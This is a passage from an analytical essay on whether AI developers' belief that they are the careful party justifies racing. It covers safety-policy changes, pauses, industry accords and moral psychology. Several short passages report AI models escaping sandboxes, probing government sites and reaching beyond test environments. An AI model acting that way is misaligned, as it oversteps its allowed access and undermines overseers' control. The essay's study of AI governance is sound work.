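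Anthropic gave a reason for each change. For instance, it thought the few employees able to steal a model added little to the risks ASL-3 was meant to address. It also added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. But a policy doesn't bind a company very tightly if the company can rewrite a standard in the month it has to meet it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the May version, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

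On 24 February 2026 Anthropic removed the pause commitment. The same day, the Secretary of Defense gave the company an ultimatum over its limits on military use. Anthropic kept those limits. The timing may be a coincidence, since a rewrite on this scale had presumably been under way for some time.

### The reasons and the reply

Anthropic's main reason was competition. If one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, it argued, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. This is the responsible-developer argument, which Anthropic was now using to justify dropping its own promise. It added that the situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before the promise had required a pause.

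Semafor reports that an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost quotes a company statement that blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. It had found that models often came close to a threshold without clearly crossing it. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. A single company might also be unable to provide some of the safeguards for later levels. Researchers at RAND had concluded that nobody could yet reliably keep out the most capable state hackers, and that doing so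 would probably require help from the national security agencies.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another problem with the old design. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic into enormous expense or a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare it. A severe penalty can weaken a promise in this way when the company that would face the penalty also decides whether it applies.

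Williams and Freund, writing for the research organisation GovAI, were at first rather negative about Anthropic dropping its commitment to pause, but became more positive. They had never thought a pause likely, and they preferred an honest withdrawal to a promise that Anthropic would not keep. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They still thought that dropping the commitment made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. A pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed others to act. A published report in which the company admits high risk and justifies going ahead anyway won't have that effect.

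Other critics were harsher. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writes that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its commitments, and that some now consider any AI company's safety promises worthless. Earlier versions of the policy did contain an exception for careless rivals, but the critics have a point about how Anthropic presented the promise. Williams and Freund note that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic didn't correct them.

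The promise did affect the company's behavior while it was manageable to keep. Anthropic says that having to meet its own ASL-3 standard led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and that the burden was reasonable. This is its own assessment, but the filters exist. Competition hadn't made Anthropic drop its existing precautions, but it had made the company unwilling to promise more demanding ones in advance, and those would matter most in a close race.

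### What Anthropic promises now

The current policy, in force since July 2026, separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also contains promises that depend on what competitors do. The strongest of these concern "highly capable" models, roughly those that could replace Anthropic's entire research staff or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
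|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
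| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing definite, though it "would strongly consider" a pause |

The promise in the top row resembles how the leader behaves in Armstrong and colleagues' model, taking as much care as its lead allows. The bottom row, where Anthropic has promised least, describes the situation that the responsible-developer argument assumes, in which a worse actor is close behind.

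Anthropic has also replaced the pause commitment with more disclosure. Every three to six months it publishes a report on the risks of its models, which outside experts must review in some circumstances. It also publishes a list of safety goals and grades itself against them. Williams and Freund welcome the reports but point out that the company still chooses the goals and judges its own progress.

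The law imposes a modest penalty for breaking some safety promises. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and allows fines of up to $1 million for a violation. A developer may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it. Anthropic keeps a separate document to comply with such laws, so its voluntary policy can be more ambitious without exposing the company to those fines.

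### Exceptions for careless rivals

Anthropic's two main American competitors also made their caution depend on other companies, with similar exceptions in the safety frameworks they published in 2025.

| Framework | When the exception applies | What the company may do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | An extreme emergency, such as a clearly bad actor about to cause a global catastrophe | Loosen its own restrictions |
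| Anthropic, October 2024 | Another developer passes a danger threshold, or is about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards, while urging the US government to act |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar protections | Decline to adopt some of the measures it recommends |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements |

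OpenAI attached the most conditions. It said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and check that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The public acknowledgement matters most because it makes it harder for the company to lower its standards quietly.

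There is a reasonable argument for these exceptions. Players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma often do well by cooperating for as long as the other side does, and a promise to be careful on the same terms gives rivals a reason to be careful too. But this works only if the rival values the cooperation. If three companies have such exceptions and a fourth is careless, its carelessness releases the other three from their promises. Each company also decides for itself whether a rival has been careless, and competition gives it a strong incentive to decide that one has.

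None of the three seems to have publicly invoked its exception. Anthropic rewrote its policy instead.

### Have companies kept their other promises?

AI companies have also made promises jointly. In July 2023, seven of them made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including to test models before release and protect model weights from theft. Nine more companies joined later. In 2025, Wang, Huang, Klyman and Bommasani wrote a detailed rubric for the commitments and scored all sixteen companies on it, giving points only for what each had publicly disclosed.

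OpenAI came first with 83 per cent, and the average was 53 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting their models' weights, where the average was 17 per cent and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. A company with excellent security would also have scored zero if it had published nothing about it, so these scores don't show that eleven companies left their models unguarded. The study mainly shows that outsiders often couldn't tell whether a company had kept its word, so *q* was low.

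At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, which made up most of the industry, promised to publish safety frameworks by the following February. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below thresholds they would set. Twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, some of them well after the deadline.

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a French nonprofit, graded those twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that copied the best feature of every existing framework would have scored only 52 per cent. Hardly any company had said what level of capability would make it pause, so most of the pause commitments made at Seoul had no usable trigger.

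The Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for a pause in AI development in 2023, grades companies' safety practices more broadly. For its December 2025 index, eight experts reviewed evidence on eight companies under 35 headings.

| Company | Overall grade |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C |
| xAI, Z.ai, Meta, DeepSeek | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− |

No company got better than a D for its plans to keep control of AI much smarter than people. The institute has strong views about AI risk, and a different panel might have graded more generously. But the companies all face much the same competition, and the differences between them are still large enough to matter, so some can evidently be more careful than others despite the pressure.

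These studies describe patchy compliance that outsiders struggle to check. None of them directly tests premise 3, which would require grading the same promises by the same standard both when the race was close and when it was less close.

### OpenAI stops training twice

The best evidence for premise 3 comes from pauses that companies have made. In August 2026, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company also kept its largest planned run on hold while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, a closed testing environment.

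OpenAI also had early evidence that its coming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability in its safety framework, so the company was close to one of its written thresholds when it stopped. It tightened its research environments, which it said caused significant costs and delays. It also expanded its monitoring, which took about 20 per cent more computing power for the activity it watched. A significant number of tasks stayed paused until staff could move them to safer systems.

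KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the pause as the company's second in three months.

OpenAI did all this with Anthropic and Google close behind or ahead, so competition doesn't rule out expensive caution. But OpenAI stopped because something had already gone wrong, and a careful developer is supposed to stop before an accident. The escape gave OpenAI an urgent practical reason to act, and a company with no safety framework might have done the same.

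### September's agreement to slow down

On 12 September 2026, leading figures at four rival AI companies endorsed slower development within nine hours (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic published *We Must Pace the Frontier* at ten in the morning. An hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed early in the afternoon, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the direction of the essay that evening. An Anthropic researcher had recently resigned with a dire public warning, and members of Congress were demanding action.

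The most concrete promise was to let independent evaluators work inside the companies, with badges, laptops and access like an employee's. Amodei committed Anthropic to this regardless of what other companies did, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*. This could provide the independent check that earlier promises lacked. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution objected that the companies will still decide what the evaluators can do until they make the details public.

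The companies were vaguer about speed. Altman wrote that progress should be slower than it could be but would still be rapid. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, people would know they were trying to win favourable regulation or votes. Altman had just postponed OpenAI's stock market listing for the year, saying the company had too much safety work to do.

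Amodei had asked for a waiver from competition law so that companies could agree on common standards and limits. Altman thought the companies didn't need to wait for one. Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, opposed the waiver because it would let a few powerful companies from one country write the rules for everyone.

The legal risk led to a lawsuit on 18 September, when people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, the Associated Press reported. They alleged that the companies' leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Under American law, a company can generally slow down by itself, but an agreement among rivals to limit what they produce is legally risky. The suit gives companies another reason to prefer separate promises, although Anthropic had explained in February why it couldn't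 make the most important promises alone.

### The White House accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred name for AI. The companies were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a two-page document with four layers of protection:

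1. Controls inside the company to monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, covering cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board to receive the reports and make sure that the company acts on them.

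The companies also agreed to keep their models from breaking into other systems. Three signatories, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, had recently disclosed that models had reached beyond their test environments.

The accord gives outside auditors a clearer formal role than the 2023 commitments to the White House did. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that companies don't have to use the same auditor or the same tests. The accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, and no penalty for ignoring it. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. The signatories wrote that it might "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

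At the signing, Trump also said the race would probably have no second place. A company that believed him would have a very large *G*.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what people intend. No incident had prompted the decision, and he said he would extend the delay if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

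Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects. The company also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

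Nine months after dropping its pause commitment, Anthropic paused part of its work, although its policy contained no promise to pause in such a case.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race, according to Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). Investors didn't seem worried. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading eleven days earlier, closed up 15.9 per cent on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

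That rise is weak evidence about the delay's cost. The technology blog Tech Trenches, which is scathing about the delay, notes that the shares were joining a set of global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy them. In October, Anthropic's share prospectus had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month", so attentive investors knew about it. The delay didn't affect the products on sale. Any cost will come in 2027, if Anthropic releases its next model after a rival does and loses customers.

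Outsiders never saw the original start date and can't see the new one, so they can't confirm Anthropic's 14-day wait. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough, and that nobody has said who will check the wait. Anthropic also decides what counts as capabilities research, which has to wait, and what counts as safety research, which doesn't.

The prospectus is the best evidence for the delay, because a company that lies to investors risks lawsuits and regulators' penalties. Even Tech Trenches accepts for this reason that Anthropic moved something. The embedded evaluators could provide better evidence by examining the company's plans and computing records and publishing what they found. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had already spent weeks inside Anthropic that autumn studying how fast the company was improving its models.

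**How much it slowed things down** METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a company that stopped all work for six weeks would still make nearly 1.8 times as much progress over the year as it had the year before, and Anthropic stopped much less than all work.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose example Gan used, modelled the consequences. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, gives a median estimate that the pretraining delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. Research continues during the delay, and the later run can presumably use what researchers learn in the meantime. Waiting periods for new models have a larger effect in the group's projections, if companies keep to them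 the whole time AI is taking over AI research.

| Wait before using a new model for AI research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, as Anthropic is trying | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, as Amodei wants the law to require | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide ranges, and they come from people who want a much longer slowdown. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years and an agreement with China. Still, two or three days is very short compared with a delay of six weeks, and the pause would gain the world little time unless that estimate is far too low.

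The six weeks were meant to do more than postpone dangerous AI. If Anthropic used them to make its models much harder to steal, it could reduce the danger even if dangerous AI arrived on the same date, because a thief could no longer erase its lead overnight. Outsiders also can't yet tell whether the security improved.

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future* on the same day. In it, Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Tech Trenches points out that they named no threshold, timetable or enforcer. Google, another rival, doesn't seem to have announced a delay of its own by early December.

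Anthropic can't delay often unless its rivals do too. Amodei himself says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Two six-week delays would use up a three-month lead.

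## What believing oneself the good party does to judgement

Premise 4 of the responsible-developer argument is that the developer correctly believes it is the careful one. Psychologists have studied how accurately people judge their own goodness and how that judgement affects their behaviour.

People may overrate their own morality, believing in their own goodness may loosen their conduct, and the same belief may make their rivals look worse than they are. The evidence that people overrate themselves is strong. The evidence that this belief loosens their conduct is weak and contested, and the evidence that it makes rivals look worse is suggestive at best. None of the evidence comes from technology developers. Most of it comes from students and people who signed up online, who were making choices with little at stake.

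### People overrate their own morality

Epley and Dunning (2000), in *Feeling "holier than thou"*, asked whether people who expect to behave better than their peers overestimate themselves or underestimate everyone else. In one study, students predicted whether they would buy a daffodil in a coming charity drive, and what share of their fellow students would. The researchers then checked how many had bought one. Dunning (2013), in *The paradox of knowing*, reports the results alongside those of similar studies from his laboratory.

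| Behaviour | What people predicted for themselves | What people predicted for their peers | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying a daffodil for charity | 83% | 56% | 43% |
| Cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 84% | 64% | 61% |
| Voting in a US presidential election | 90% | 67% | 61% |
| Helping to pick up a spilled jigsaw puzzle, when alone | About 90% | 72% | 50% |
| Helping to pick up the puzzle, in a group of three | About 90% | 50% | 23% |

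In every row, people predicted their peers' behaviour more accurately than their own. They were slightly too generous about their peers too, so they weren't being cynical about them.

The jigsaw study matters most for premise 4. Its participants understood that people often fail to help when others are doing nothing. They expected the presence of a group to cut other people's helping by 22 percentage points, close to the real drop of 27, but not to affect their own. Dunning calls this "misguided exceptionalism". A developer claims the same kind of exemption if it expects competition to make its rivals reckless but expects to stay careful itself.

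Rating yourself above average can be reasonable, because you know more about yourself than about strangers, and it is sensible to keep your guesses about strangers near the middle of the scale. Tappin and McKay (2016), in *The Illusion of Moral Superiority*, tried to estimate how much of the gap between people's ratings of themselves and of others this caution could justify. In their main analysis, 270 people rated how well each of 30 traits described themselves and the average person, and how desirable it was, on a scale from 1 to 7. Their mean rating for honesty was 5.9 for themselves and 4.4 for the average person. For trustworthiness, the figures were 6.1 and 4.3.

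For each extra point of desirability, people rated a moral trait 0.76 points higher in themselves but only 0.21 points higher in the average person. Almost everyone rated their own morals about equally highly, so each person's self-rating was a good guide to other people's. Tappin and McKay calculated that someone who reasoned well from that similarity, and who rated the average person as these participants did, would have rated themselves only 0.25 points higher for each extra point of desirability. Caution about judging others therefore explained very little of the gap. By this measure, 90 per cent of people irrationally inflated their morality, compared with 81 per cent for traits to do with competence and effort and 50 per cent for sociability, where there was no inflation on average.

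The method can't identify the people who really are better than average, and it compares people's descriptions of one another, not their conduct. But the results suggest that a sincere belief in one's own goodness is very common, even among people with little basis for it. Tappin and McKay cite earlier research in which violent criminals considered themselves more moral than law-abiding people.

When nearly all developers believe they are careful, that belief is poor evidence that any one of them is. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and that 95 per cent of the careful ones and 90 per cent of the careless ones think they are careful. A developer who thinks it is careful then has a 51 per cent chance of being right, barely above the 50 per cent chance that any developer is careful.

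### Whether feeling good about oneself loosens conduct

Psychologists call it moral licensing when people do something good and then feel free to behave worse. In the best-known experiments, published by Benoît Monin and Dale Miller in 2001, people who had a chance to reject openly prejudiced statements were later more likely to show prejudice in an imaginary hiring decision. If developers behave the same way, a company that has just published excellent safety research might take a risk with its next model.

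Monin and Miller found an effect of 0.87 standard deviations, but a large replication at many universities found 0.15. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. *Influences of Past Moral Behavior on Future Behavior* (Ferguson, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports both figures and lists failed replications of three other well-known licensing experiments. In one of these replications, people who recalled a good deed gave more to charity afterwards, the opposite of what licensing predicts.

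Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Licensing via Credentials*, repeated another of Monin and Miller's experiments, this time with 932 Americans. Some participants first had a chance to hire a candidate from a disadvantaged group. This made almost no difference to the prejudice participants appeared to show when they later chose between candidates of different ethnicities (0.02 to 0.08). When they chose between men and women, those given the chance appeared less prejudiced, by 0.38 to 0.50.

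Attempts to pool all the experiments have also produced very different results. Positive numbers in this table mean that people behaved worse after doing good.

| Analysis | Experiments | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Two early meta-analyses, 2015 and 2017 | Those whose authors expected licensing | 0.31 and 0.32 |
| A 2019 reanalysis of the same data that allowed for unpublished failures | The same | −0.05 or 0.18, depending on the method |
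| Ferguson and colleagues, 2024 | Those that gave people a chance to do something bad after doing good | 0.25 |
| Ferguson and colleagues, 2024 | Those that asked for a small charitable favour, then a larger one | −0.44 |
| Rotella and colleagues, 2025 | Those in which somebody was watching | 0.51 |
| Rotella and colleagues, 2025 | Those in which nobody was watching | −0.01 |

A good deed can also commit people to more good deeds. Someone who has agreed to help promote a blood drive, for example, is more likely to sign up to give blood.

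The newest analysis, *Observation moderates the moral licensing effect* by Rotella, Jung and colleagues (2025), covers 115 experiments with 21,770 people. After a correction for publication bias, the data from experiments where somebody was watching were about nine times more likely if licensing happens than if it doesn't. Where nobody was watching, the data were about nine times more likely if licensing doesn't happen. Rotella and colleagues conclude that people with a good reputation can risk a lapse, and that this is why so many online replications failed. That is plausible, but the watched and unwatched experiments may also have differed in other ways.

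Many people watch AI companies, so if Rotella and colleagues are right, a good public reputation could do more to make a company careless than its staff's private opinion of themselves. However, these experiments measured small lapses, often minutes after a good deed, which are very different from decisions that hundreds of people make over several years.

Thinking yourself better than other people is also different from having just done a good deed. There is less evidence on moral superiority and, if anything, it suggests the opposite effect. *Self-enhancement in moral hypocrisy* describes one study in which feeling superior was unrelated to how trusting or trustworthy people were in games with money. In two others, people made to feel superior then behaved more morally or were more willing to help.

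### When a good self-image keeps people honest

Psychologists say people have a strong moral identity when being moral is central to how they see themselves. In 2012, Katherine DeCelles and three colleagues tested whether a strong moral identity changes how power affects people. About a hundred students wrote about either a time they had felt powerful or an ordinary day. Each could then take up to ten points from a shared pool. More points improved a student's chance of winning a $100 lottery, but if the group took too many, nobody would win.

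Students who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, students with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and students with a strong one about 5.5. Feeling powerful made those with a weak moral identity greedier and those with a strong one more restrained. The researchers found a similar pattern among working adults, and concluded that power makes people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision.

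This partly supports premise 4, because it suggests that putting conscientious people in charge of something powerful can make them more careful. But the students were sharing a pool with their own group, with no rival trying to empty it first. The effect also depended on their caring about being moral, which isn't the same as believing that everyone else is worse.

A public reputation can also restrain its owner. In experiments that Jillian Jordan and colleagues published in 2017, people judged a wrongdoer more harshly if that person had earlier condemned the same wrong. A company that advertises its caution gives critics a standard to quote back at it. It also tends to attract employees who join because of that standard and may leave if the company drops it.

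Rotella and colleagues found that moral licensing, in which a good name excuses a lapse, was no stronger when it was ambiguous whether people had done anything wrong. They were looking for something like a pattern in which a good name excuses doubtful lapses but makes flagrant ones more damaging.

### Whether rivals look worse than they are

In the summer of 1960 Urie Bronfenbrenner, a Russian-born American psychologist, travelled around the Soviet Union and talked to people he met in places such as parks, shops and restaurants. He spoke Russian and often went without an official guide. In 1961 he reported that Soviet citizens' picture of the United States was a "mirror image" of the American picture of the Soviet Union. People in each country said the other was the aggressor and couldn't be trusted. They said its government exploited and deceived its people, who didn't really support it,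 and that its policies bordered on madness.

He also told a story about American schoolchildren who saw photographs of Russian roads lined with young trees. When asked why the trees were there, one child suggested they stopped people from seeing what lay beyond the road, and another suggested that planting them made work for prisoners. The children thought trees along American roads were for shade.

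Bronfenbrenner relied on conversations, not a survey, and Soviet citizens had reasons to be careful about what they told a foreigner. Two mirror-image pictures can't both be entirely right, but one can be much more accurate than the other, and the Soviet Union did deceive its people on a scale that the United States didn't. Bronfenbrenner also couldn't tell whether each side's belief in its own goodness had caused its low opinion of the other or whether propaganda had produced both. Plous's later surveys found that each superpower misread what the other wanted, which fits Bronfenbrenner's account, but they can't settle which explanation is right either.

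Psychologists also disagree about how accurately ordinary people judge others. Tappin and McKay found that the people who most inflated their own morality were also the least accurate about the average person. But they measured accuracy against people's descriptions of themselves, which are flattering, and calculated both quantities from the same ratings, so some of this link comes from the method. The daffodil study compared people's judgements with behaviour and found that they were not too harsh on their peers. Those peers were fellow students, though, and people may be less fair to an enemy or a competitor.

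Tappin and McKay suggest that suspicion of strangers may be the safer mistake, because trusting a dishonest person can do more harm than distrusting an honest one. Suspicion isn't clearly safer in a race, because a developer with high enmity towards a rival has more reason to cut its own safety precautions to stop that rival winning.

### Fritz Haber and chlorine

Fritz Haber is a hard case for the responsible-developer argument because he had much of what the Chicago physicists lacked. He was one of the most respected chemists in Germany, and his method of synthesising ammonia made cheap fertiliser possible on a huge scale. When the First World War began, he put his Berlin institute at the army's service. By early 1915 he had persuaded the high command to try releasing chlorine from cylinders so that the wind would carry it to the enemy trenches.

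Haber then recruited scientists for the new gas troops, including Otto Hahn and James Franck, who thirty years later led the committee that wrote the Franck Report. Haber also went to the front to supervise preparations for the attack. On 22 April 1915 the troops released about 150 tonnes of chlorine near Ypres, in Belgium. Estimates of the dead range from about a thousand to five thousand.

Hahn later recalled telling Haber that gas would break the Hague Convention, the treaty on the laws of war. Haber replied that the French had already used gas-filled ammunition, and that gas would save countless lives if it ended the war sooner. The French had indeed used cartridges filled with tear gas, but Haber treated these as if they answered Hahn's objection, even though tear gas is very different from a cloud meant to kill.

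Haber wanted the army to use more gas. He complained that the generals had treated Ypres as a trial, with too few reserves to exploit the gap the chlorine opened in the Allied line. He spent the rest of the war developing new gases and supervising their use, and afterwards he still argued that gas was no crueller than flying metal.

Crown Prince Rupprecht of Bavaria, who commanded an army on the Western Front, saw the danger more clearly. He warned that the enemy would copy the weapon and could use it more often, because the wind usually blew towards the German lines. The British released chlorine at Loos five months after the German attack at Ypres. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers on all sides by the end of the war and did not shorten it.

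Haber had real influence over how Germany used his weapon, and he sincerely believed that using it would do good. He used that influence to press for more gas, so he wasn't a steward. The generals could still have refused. French and British chemists also made poison gas for their armies, so Haber may not have been worse than his rivals. His high opinion of his cause may not explain what he did, since ambition and wartime patriotism could be enough. But his case shows that a developer can believe it is doing good, have real influence over how its technology is used, and still make things much worse.

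### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years on pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Outlook Business quotes him as saying that many people at OpenAI hadn't fully taken in the stakes, and that people at Anthropic had but were racing anyway because they believed "no one else will act responsibly". He called this "a hubristic gamble" that a private company shouldn't take.

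Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, notes that Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure on the people doing it, though he didn't call it fake.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said in an interview the next day that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he expected that pressure to race would eventually make a company cut corners or skip steps in overseeing its models. He also said there sometimes seemed to be "maybe excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help justify pushing ahead.

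Coxon described colleagues who trusted themselves more than anyone else and perhaps thought too badly of their rivals, but he did not describe them acting carelessly.

Several colleagues supported him, but not all of them agreed with the same claim. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that "Jacob is correct here", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). He confirmed that people at the company really believe AI could kill everyone, and he put the chance above 10 per cent within a decade. He thought Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, and he didn't say whether its rivals would do worse.

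Samuel Marks, another Anthropic safety researcher, came closer to Coxon's point. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. In the thread, which The Code reposted, he added that many AI developers' staff "desperately want to slow down", and that he stays at Anthropic because he hopes his safety work will make extinction less likely. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a third colleague, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

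These people hardly play down the danger or exaggerate how well they understand their own models. But someone can admit to having no plan and still overrate their side compared with its rivals. The jigsaw participants overrated their side, and they too would no doubt have admitted to plenty of faults.

Dario Amodei told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. Mint's *'World has to work together...'* reports that, according to Amodei, Coxon had called Anthropic "the most responsible player" and had been criticising the whole industry for moving too fast. Coxon's own post had said that neither company was acting responsibly. Both statements can be true, because the most responsible company in an industry may still not be responsible enough. Premise 4 needs only the comparative claim.

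Amodei also disliked stating the risk as a single number such as 10 per cent. According to Hindustan Times' *Could AI kill humans?*, he preferred to "focus on our agency" because the risk would be very low if people took the right paths. He warned that if "we" went too slowly, "the wrong people" would be in charge. Dunning finds that people who overestimate their own good behaviour give their intentions more weight than the pressures on them, and Amodei's reasoning is similar. However, he was talking about choices the whole industry has to make together, and he wanted a slowdown that would ease those pressures.

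Coxon's evidence is limited because he had been at Anthropic for only four months, and a pretraining researcher might not see every decision about safety. He left two months before his Anthropic equity would have vested, which removed some of the financial temptation that could have undermined his credibility, though he still owned equity in OpenAI. His post had more than 100 million views within days, but its popularity is little evidence that he was right. Mrinank Sharma had resigned from Anthropic's safeguards team in February with a similarly grave warning, and Lichtenberg puts his audience at about a million.

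### Telling justified confidence from flattery

A developer's sincerity is little help in predicting whether it will act responsibly, since Haber was sincere. An outsider's prediction would be more useful. Dunning recommends getting predictions about ourselves from another person who knows a little about us. In one of his voting studies, people predicted whether they would vote, and strangers who had read just five facts about each of them predicted it about as accurately. The strangers' predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with actual voting, compared with 0.51 for people's own predictions.

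Outside evaluators working within AI companies could do something similar. Before a model is finished, they could write down what they expect the company to do if a rival releases a better one, or if a safety test gives an awkward result. The company would write its own forecast, and both would later publish how accurate they had been. If the company repeatedly predicted more caution than it showed, and the evaluators' forecasts were more accurate, its confidence in itself would look like flattery. That confidence would be better founded if the company was as cautious as it had forecast, including when it was losing to a rival.

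A company that is sure it is careful may feel it doesn't need such checks. In another study Dunning describes, people thought a service that monitored spending would help others keep to a budget but would hardly help them. People randomly assigned to the service were about 11 per cent more likely to meet their goals. A developer's willingness to accept a check it can't easily remove is therefore better evidence of its care than its opinion of whether it needs one.

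Developers can also test themselves by asking whether they would call a rival responsible if it had trained the same model, got the same test results and given the same excuse for going ahead. Haber would have struggled with this question, because he treated French tear gas as an outrage that justified a reply and German chlorine as a way to save lives. A developer that is justified in believing itself more careful than its rivals should be able to name evidence that would persuade it that a rival was more careful, and should sometimes find some.

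Evidence like this can tell us far more about whether a developer is careful than its belief in itself does. Suppose again that half of all developers are careful, and that careful developers pass an outside test 80 per cent of the time and careless ones 20 per cent. A developer that passes then has an 80 per cent chance of being careful, compared with 51 per cent for one known only to believe it is careful.

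## Companies founded to be the responsible AI developer

A careful developer can still make a technology more dangerous by hurrying its rivals. Premise 5 of the responsible-developer argument is that a careful developer's example raises its rivals' standards by more than its presence speeds them up. AI companies offer a good test because several were founded partly out of distrust of the existing leaders. Most of these founders also set up a legal structure to protect their company's purpose. It matters whether those structures held, because a company that abandons its own standards can't raise its rivals' standards by example.

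### DeepMind's ethics board

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it for $600 million in January 2014. Hodson writes in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis wanted Google's money and computing power without losing control, and spent much of the previous year negotiating for both. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor, believed Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms". An article on the Oxford Martin School website quotes him as saying DeepMind accepted it partly because Google promised a neutral board to oversee ethics and safety.

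The two companies signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, which gave an Ethics Board control of any AGI that DeepMind built. One of Hodson's sources said the agreement had legal force, and another said all three founders sat on the board. The companies didn't name the members, so outsiders couldn't tell what the board did, if anything.

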